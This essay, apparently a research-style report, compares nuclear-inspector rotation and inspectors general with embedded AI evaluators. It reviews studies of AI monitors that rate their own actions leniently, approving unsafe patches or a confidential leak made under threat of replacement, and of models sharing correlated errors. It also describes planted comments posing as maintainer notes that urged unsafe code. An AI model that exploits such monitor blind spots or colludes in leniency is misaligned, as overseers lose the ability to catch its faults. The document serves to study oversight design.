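| From late 1997 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save $1.75 million in moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

Most of this history comes from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's senior manager. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest change.

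The official reviews found little evidence of lost objectivity, but their methods for detecting it were weak. GAO reported that the NRC had found no significant problem but noted that its tests of objectivity were limited. One inspector had compromised himself by accepting free event tickets from a utility employee, but he worked from a regional office. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory moves, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped but gave no measurements. None of this evidence is like the rechecks in Gujarat, which could show that an auditor's reading was false.

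The reviews had better evidence about the drawbacks of moving inspectors. Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to know a plant well, since plants differ in design and in how companies run them. That is 20% to 40% of a five-year stay and 10% to 20% of a ten-year one. Some residents said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in isolated faults they had noted early on, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems.

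Compulsory moves also cause inspectors to leave. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Many of those who left had received notice of a move or expected one. In 1997, Callan found that residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. Their completed stays would be longer, but many inspectors were still learning their plants. Losses from the program had doubled in three years, from 11.0% to 22.3%. Callan did not blame the stay limit for this increase, and more than half of the losses were promotions and transfers within the NRC.

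Even a well-trained inspector can be assigned to a plant outside their expertise. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, recalls teaching a new NRC recruit who had 30 years' experience with one reactor type but was taking the course on another. He also cites an inspector general's survey in which 19% of resident inspectors felt that the NRC had not properly considered expertise when assigning inspectors to sites.

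The NRC now relies more on supervision. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025) requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and record an opinion on the inspector's objectivity, which the manual defines as being neither partial to the company nor antagonistic toward it. They must also ask the company for feedback on inspections. This feedback may expose an unfair inspector, but it also lets the company complain about one who is merely strict.

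### Embedded evaluators in AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. These embedded evaluators would be people, though they may use AI. The safety research company Apollo Research argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release, but Apollo argues that by then the model may already have caused harm during internal use. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and testers cannot learn about those by questioning the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

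Many of those monitors are AI evaluators. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that companies often build these monitors from their own internal models and now rely on them as the main check on internal agents. An embedded evaluator would test whether a monitor notices an agent that tries to subvert it. This resembles the inspector general's audit of the NRC, in which one checker examines another without getting involved in the underlying work.

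The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, set out five conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, have no other significant business with it, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should host several evaluation organizations and let them report disagreements.
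- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings, subject to limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate, and evaluators need funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors.

The letter's requests do not include the power to stop a training run or a release, so these evaluators would report and leave action to others. The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of how to codify such terms.

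The first arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publish the limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what the team could not examine. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four organizations but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the policy institute GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern.

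In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the evaluators are independent. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organizations, and staff move among all three kinds of organization. He asks whether the public would trust evaluators of oil companies with similar ties. He does not show that these ties changed any particular finding.

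People involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1, the only response from that side he mentions. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the standard has large gaps. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not about whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the evaluators could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent a company from using future access as leverage, since an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

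AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which would seem to cover a job offer, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's evidence is the evaluators' own published disclosures. Some medical guideline panels let members with a relevant financial tie join the discussion but not vote, and evaluators could adopt a similar rule for staff who are discussing jobs with the company.

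Future access is harder to fix because the company decides whom to invite. In Gujarat, plants rewarded lenient auditors by hiring them again, until a reform took that choice away. In its letter, the Forum asks for secure funding and protection from retaliation but leaves AI companies to choose their evaluators. Resident inspectors don't face this problem because a nuclear plant cannot choose a different regulator or turn its inspectors away, even though the NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. An AI company could come closer to this arrangement by letting an outside body choose the evaluators and giving them a right to return for several years.

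### Rules that bent and rules that held

The argument for permanently barring evaluators from acting rests partly on the premise that if anyone can lift the bar, someone will lift it under pressure. The history of the stay limit fits this premise well. NRC managers could change the limit themselves, and they or the commissioners loosened it whenever moves became expensive or posts were hard to fill. In 2024 the NRC introduced a process for exceptions to the seven-year limit, while another part of its manual still gave the limit as absolute. The NRC Office of the Inspector General warned that such inconsistency could undermine confidence in the agency's integrity. The NRC resolved the inconsistency by deleting the absolute limit and keeping the exceptions.

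The ban on giving inspectors general program responsibilities has held up much better. A department head cannot waive it. Only Congress can repeal it, and it has kept the ban for more than four decades. Private companies have also gone to court when an inspector general took on a department's work.

The legal form may be only part of the explanation, however. The NRC spends money and loses experience every time it enforces the stay limit, whereas a department gives up little under the ban on running programs because it already has people to run them. If no one else in a department could do the work, Congress might have faced more pressure for an exception. The comparison therefore best supports a permanent bar where another agent or person can take over the work.

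Whether the rule was worth keeping also matters. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported ten-year stays because having to move every seven years made posts hard to fill, and the NRC reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025. An inspector with eight years at one plant may be too friendly with its managers, but a vacant post has no inspector to find faults. A stay limit that nobody could change might have left more posts empty.

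### Removing the inspector

A president can weaken an inspector general without repealing the ban. In January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case, and Trump gave neither.

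Eight of those dismissed sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals broke the law but refused to order the government to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give proper notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. The ruling did not give them the month or the written explanation that the notice requirement could have provided.

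Withholding money can also weaken the offices. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that runs many of the inspectors general's websites, and some of the sites went offline for weeks. The offices could still write reports, but the public had trouble finding them.

The power to act does not protect an official from dismissal either. NRC commissioners can vote to shut down a plant, yet the president dismissed Hanson the day after his vote on the stay limit. There is no sign that the vote was the reason. Letting inspectors general run programs would not have prevented their dismissal, and it would have given them work of their own to defend.

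Embedded evaluators are even easier to sideline because their access depends on agreements with the companies they examine. A company that dislikes a report can ignore it, then decline to renew the agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

When an inspector general leaves, the department's payments continue. The online shop can instead set its payment tool to block any refund that lacks a fresh verdict from the checker. Switching the checker off will then stop the refunds, and someone will soon notice. Whoever controls the payment tool could remove that requirement, so the shop should give that control to someone who is not responsible for clearing the backlog.

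## Models that grade their own actions

The US judges who kept an inspector general out of routine tax audits reasoned that the office could not independently judge work it had taken over. This concern is easier to test with a language model, because researchers can show it the same action twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that write code and use computers in *Self-Attribution Bias*, and found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, the researchers forced models to click a phishing link. The models later rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

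### Three ways to ask for a rating

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's, and any text in the model's turns looks like something the model has already said or done. Khullar and colleagues used this to ask for ratings in three formats.

In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch (a set of code changes) and rates it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context format, which served as the baseline, the user starts a new conversation by presenting the patch and asking for a rating, normally without naming an author.

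The researchers also varied who had really produced the action. The model rated either its own output (on-policy evaluation) or a fixed example from another model or a person (off-policy evaluation). To put a fixed example in the previous-turn format, they inserted it into the conversation as if the model had written it.

They drew most of their evidence from four sets of tasks:

- **Code correctness.** Models wrote patches for real problems in open-source software. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and ran tests to find out which patches worked.
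- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments in the code that posed as notes from its maintainers and urged unsafe practices. They kept only the patches that followed this advice, then asked how risky each patch was or whether to approve it.
- **Confidential email.** An AI assistant handled a company's email under threat of replacement, and could forward secret documents to outsiders.
- **Computer use.** Models rated 200 prewritten situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. All of these were fixed examples.

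The paper lists eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all dating from 2024 or 2025, but gives the total as ten. It reports individual results for ten of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for GPT-4o.

### Leniency where it does most harm

For code correctness, the tests showed which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two passing patches are rated 9 and 7 and two failing patches are rated 8 and 3, the passing patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

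When models rated their own patches in a fresh context, AUROC was 0.99, meaning the ratings put about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order. AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format (about 8 pairs in 100) and 0.89 in the same-turn format (about 11 in 100).

AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. Adding a point to every rating would not have lowered it, because the order of the ratings would have stayed the same.

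The bias also affected decisions. In one code-risk setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the monitor's own work. The share of unsafe patches that get through still depends on the starting rate. If that rate were 2%, for example, a fivefold increase would raise it to only 10%.

In the confidential-email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. A gate set to stop anything rated above 5 would have blocked the email in the first case and allowed it in the second. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer, so random variation cannot explain most of the reversals.

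The argument rests mainly on the coding and email results, because results on simpler questions were weaker and less consistent. According to the paper's text, models rated essays about ethical dilemmas more leniently under self-attribution, but the labels on its results table imply that seven of the ten models became harsher.

Khullar and colleagues also compare a monitor's leniency toward its own harmful actions to collusion. The models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own, yet their ratings had a similar effect. Ruling out scheming therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure, and the failure is weak evidence of scheming.

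### Being told and having done

Telling a model that it wrote a patch typically did not make it as lenient as having the patch in its own earlier turn. In fresh contexts, the researchers told the model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. When the model's own patch was in its earlier turn, the risk ratings fell well outside that range.

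Labels can sometimes bias scores, however. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list and then judge one another's choices. Calling a set of choices "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it. That is about 7% of the scale's range, while half a point on the ten-point scale is 5%, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label added only about 0.2 points to an overall score out of ten and lowered the feasibility ratings.

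An action's place in the conversation affects a model's judgement of it more than a label saying who produced it. Khullar and colleagues suspect that this is because producing an action works as a commitment, and because training models to behave as coherent agents distorts their later judgement. On this account, an earlier turn is part of the behavior that the model is continuing, whereas a label is only a user's claim about some text.

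But placement alone does not explain the coding results. When the researchers put another model's patch in the rating model's earlier turn, the ratings were usually inflated only slightly or not at all.

| Who wrote the patch | In a user's message, fresh context | In the rating model's earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | Little extra leniency | Clearly inflated ratings |
| Another model | Little extra leniency | Usually little inflation |

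The models therefore seem to recognise their own work, though the experiments do not show how. Ratings can also shift without recognition. In the prewritten computer-use situations, placing the action in the model's own turn shifted the ratings even though the model had not produced the action.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had produced the action.

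### Why tests on fixed examples mislead

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to check its own patches. It collects another model's patches, runs tests to learn which ones work, inserts each patch into the agent's earlier turn and asks the agent for a rating. Broken patches score around 3 and working ones around 8, so the company approves anything rated 6 or more. In use, the agent rates its own patches and gives many of the broken ones a 6, so they are approved, although the trial suggested the agent would catch nearly all broken patches.

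AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats when another model had written the code, but 0.92 and 0.89 when the monitor had written it. This comparison is flawed because GPT-5 rated its own code while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, so the two conditions differed in which model was the monitor as well as in whether it had written the code. But the researchers also compared many pairs of models, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where the same model wrote and rated the code.

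A better trial would use the agent's own recent output in the format the company plans to use. Developers have reasons to like the risky formats, since a follow-up question is easy to add and can reuse computation the model has already done on the conversation. "Confessions", a technique that asks a model to report its own misconduct, also presents the conduct as the model's own.

The bias may look different in long-running agents. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not test agents that had worked for many turns, or agents whose software had condensed the early part of the conversation. The bias may also be weaker in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, gave models a position they did not favor and attributed it either to their own past judgement or to someone else. Older models adopted the position far more often when it was supposedly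 theirs, but the effect was much weaker in five newer models. If the same is true when models rate actions, the figures above overstate the problem in current models.

### A new conversation or a new model

In an online discussion of the results, a reader asked whether monitors rate their own output more leniently even when nothing in the conversation marks it as theirs. The researchers compared fresh-context ratings across pairs of models and found minimal systematic leniency of this kind. Chae and colleagues found something similar for unlabelled story choices after accounting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges.

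Although the accountants' code treats a review of a colleague's work as self-review, a second copy of a model does not appear to count as the same judge for self-attribution bias. A copy that sees the work in a new conversation behaves much like an outsider, so removing this bias does not require a different model.

A different model may still catch different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 faults in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model from another developer did not score significantly better as a reviewer than Opus did in a fresh session. But one review by each caught 56.7% of the faults, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may reflect that model's ability more than the use of two different models.

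Song's experiments support using a fresh context less strongly than the ratings do. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Opus reviewed the same material either in the session that produced it or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were real with the share of planted faults that the review found. A fresh review scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in that session 21.7%. Only the difference between the fresh review and the second review was statistically reliable. Asking for a list of faults may leave less room for leniency than asking for a score. The study is also small, and its Opus records are hard to verify because they contain no raw model output.

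### What a fresh context cannot supply

An unbiased evaluator can still lack the skill to find mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked reviewer agents to assess patches that a separate agent on the same model had written for 100 difficult coding tasks. Reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the patches worked. Across three models, the reviewers' estimates separated working patches from failing ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. The 0.99 AUROC that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context should not be expected on harder tasks.

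Asking the reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failing patches that they rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For the GPT model, though, the instruction lowered the ratings of good and bad patches about equally, so it didn't help the model tell them apart.

The problem persists in newer models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code without knowing who wrote it. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

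Some reviewers may also favor their own model's code even in a fresh context. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT reviewers gave patches by their own model an average 74% chance of success and patches by Gemini 51%. But Gemini reviewers also rated GPT's patches above their own, and GPT's patches worked more often over the full set of tasks, so quality may explain part of the gap. A model reviewing in a new conversation may still misread a request that it misread while writing, or it may still show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others.

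### An evaluator that repairs and then approves

An evaluator might reject a worker's patch, write a corrected version and approve that. The original patch appears in a user message, and nothing presents it as the evaluator's own work. The corrected version appears in the evaluator's own turn. If the evaluator approves it in a later reply, this is the previous-turn format. If it writes and approves the correction in one reply, this is the same-turn format. The shop's checker is also grading its own work when it rewrites a refund and approves it. Khullar and colleagues did not test repairs, and a small correction to another agent's patch may cause less bias than a patch the evaluator wrote from scratch.

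An agent's repairs also need to be checked. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. When an agent's work on a request failed hidden tests, the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to fix the work. This raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. But the share in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

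The argument for permanently barring evaluators from acting had as its first premise that an evaluator that acts will come to judge its own work. The experiments support this premise for an evaluator that repairs and approves in one conversation, and they show that its verdicts can be much worse as a result. They do not show that an evaluator must never repair anything. A pipeline could avoid most of this bias by sending each repair to a new conversation for review, even with the same model. The software should open that conversation itself, because telling the evaluator to "review this as if someone else wrote it" leaves the repair in the evaluator's own turn.

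Barring the evaluator from acting would also stop it from approving its own repairs, but it would still see its past verdicts. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, models defended a position they had not originally preferred because they had committed to it one round earlier. An evaluator that has rejected a draft might likewise defend the rejection when the worker appeals, even if it has never changed any code. Sending the appeal to a fresh context would avoid this problem.

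The other option is to return the work to whoever wrote it. A worker may not find the mistake without help. Song cites research by Tsui in which 14 open models failed, at an average rate of 64.5%, to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside. Yet workers seem willing to accept a correction from someone else. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-tier models edits that a program had confirmed as valid. Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to drafts they had just written, while different models seeing the same drafts for the first time rejected 20.4%, a difference that chance could explain. The edits were simple, such as adding a required word, so the result may not extend to a disputed design.

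The evaluator does not have to write the correction. Cuadron and Gupta compared kinds of feedback on two models and found that telling a model once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that its work had failed.

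## Evaluators and workers built on the same or similar models

An evaluator may misread a request the same way the worker did, even in a new conversation. Running the evaluator on a different base model may help, but how much depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same question about programmers in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having several programmers write the same program separately, then having the programs vote on each output.

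### Twenty-seven programs for one task

This method, called N-version programming, relies on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that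 had already been run on several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two tests, eight programs failed. One California program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have had none in common.

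Some of the mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The task was small and the programmers were students, though the most experienced of them also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson conclude that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if their faults were independent, not that they are useless. Shape of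 Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, because language models have made them easy to write.

### When two models are both wrong

Language models may have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked at the questions both models in a pair got wrong.

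On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, pairs of the 71 models there agreed 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, most questions have nine wrong answers, and two wrong models would agree about 13% of the time by chance. Pairs of its 349 models agreed 42% of the time.

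Choosing a model from another company reduced the overlap, but not by much. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture (the underlying design of the network) about 8, and the same difference in accuracy about 5. Part of the accuracy effect may come from mistakes in the leaderboards' answer keys, because if a key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and be counted as sharing an error.

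Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

One study tested how similarity between models affects evaluation by using the best model from each company as an answer key for other models. Such a judge passes a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answers were mistaken.

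### Measuring how alike two models are

Anyone choosing an evaluator would like a single number for how similar it is to the worker. Raw agreement won't do, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure called CAPA, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

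CAPA = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. For each question, take the probability that the first model gives to an option, multiply it by the probability that the second model gives to the same option, and add up the results for all the options. A is the average of these sums over all the questions. C is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are as accurate as these:

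C = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. m is the chance that two wrong answers match, which is 1 divided by the number of wrong options, averaged over the questions.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option each time. Then m is 1/3 and C is 0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3, or about 0.653. Suppose also that their errors overlap on 12 questions, and that they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those. They are both right on 72 questions, so they agree on 80 in total and A is 0.80. CAPA is then 0.147 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

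Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

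Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favor candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce the same pattern without preferring similar models. If it grades each answer by comparing it with the answer it would have given, it will pass wrong answers that match its own, and similar models give more of those.

Both studies found that errors become more alike as models improve. If this trend has continued since 2025, today's best models will make fewer mistakes than the models in these studies, but when one makes a mistake, another will be more likely to make the same one.

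### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of the faults in a worker's output. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose their misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is then:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

So 12% of the faults get past both evaluators. The second evaluator is still worth having, since one alone would let 20% through, but 12% is three times the 4% that would get through if their errors were independent.

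Some pipelines use longer chains of evaluators, in which work passes only if every evaluator accepts it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models such chains when the evaluators share weaknesses. Each fault in the model has its own chance of being missed by an evaluator, so some faults are easy for all the evaluators to catch and others are hard for all of them. The table applies Han's formula to the same 20% miss rate and correlation of 0.5.

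| Evaluators in the chain | Faults that all of them miss, if independent | Faults that all of them miss, at a correlation of 0.5 | Share of the faults reaching the last evaluator that it misses, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 84% |

The last column shows why extra evaluators add so little. The first evaluator catches most of the faults. The second gets only the ones the first missed, which it tends to miss too. By the fifth, nearly all the remaining faults are hard for the whole group. The 12% follows from the miss rate and the correlation alone, but the later rows also depend on the curve Han assumes for how difficulty varies between faults.

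Evaluators of the same kind may all miss certain faults. If 5% of bad refund drafts exploit a misunderstanding that all copies of a model share, a hundred copies in a row will still pass that 5%. Each extra evaluator may also reject good work. Han shows that a long enough chain of evaluators can even make the work that passes less reliable, because it may eliminate good answers faster than convincing bad ones. In one example, each evaluator accepts 67% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones on average, yet almost all the answers that pass a very long chain are wrong.

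Han tested the mathematics on simulated data, so a company would have to measure the correlation in its own pipeline. It needs only two separate verdicts on each of a set of known mistakes. Suppose the online shop collects 100 bad drafts and runs its checker on them twice, each time in a new conversation. If the checker misses 20 drafts each time, including 12 that it misses both times, the correlation is 0.5. Han stresses that the mistakes must be ones the worker made. If the evaluator and the worker misunderstand the same things, the evaluator may be much better at finding faults that a researcher planted than at finding the worker's own.

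When the correlation is high, Han recommends changing the model family, the type of check or the source of evidence instead of adding more evaluators. Even changing the family may not help much. Han cites research by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models from seven families, voting as judges, supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

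Scientific reviewing is a demanding test of how much a panel of different models can catch. In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues posted a study of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), they had eight models, each from a different family, review the papers, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They then compared the models' reviews with those written by human reviewers.

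The eight-model panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is useful but far short of eight. This comparison doesn't measure correlation directly, because it also depends on how good each model is. The written reviews are more revealing. Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Wei and colleagues gave the models no credit here for weaknesses that only the models had noticed, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI reviews were worse overall.

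When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. The nine unanimously went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same reviews.

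*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found a similar false consensus among AI agents that analyzed the same financial data. A round of AI review left the spread of their results almost unchanged. Showing the agents examples of good analyses reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents whose choice of measure converged, but mostly because they copied the examples. Some agents had measured trading volume in shares and others in dollars. After seeing the examples, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars, though they had no analytical reason to switch.

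*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers, which it calls a hivemind effect. However, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A journal could reasonably prefer one AI review to a human one, but still gain much less than it expects from commissioning eight, because AI reviewers agree with each other too much.

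Models can also judge reliably when the question is narrow. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a panel of models to decide whether a review had mentioned a planted error. For one randomly chosen paper, one author made the same decisions without seeing the panel's, and the two agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel decided that the review had mentioned the error and the author thought it had not.

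### Preferring familiar text

An evaluator can share a worker's errors without favoring the worker. If the shop's checker misreads the refund policy, it will pass the $68 refund no matter which model drafted it. When an evaluator has self-preference, its verdict depends on whether its own model wrote the draft. If it also favors related models from the same developer, it has a family preference.

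To separate self-preference from quality, researchers can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues did this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. If the model that wrote an answer ranked it second and the other seven models ranked it fourth on average, the self-preference was two places.

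All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This preference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not follow answer quality. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but most of that high ranking was deserved, since the other judges also put Opus 5 first. The small Qwen model ranked its own answers above competitors' only 18.8% of the time, yet still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

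Widening the comparison to both models in a family gave almost the same figure, 1.27 places. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it can't show how much a judge favors a sibling model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem because no judge assessed its own answers. In panels drawn from four older families of open models, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Changing the make-up of a panel that balanced the families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

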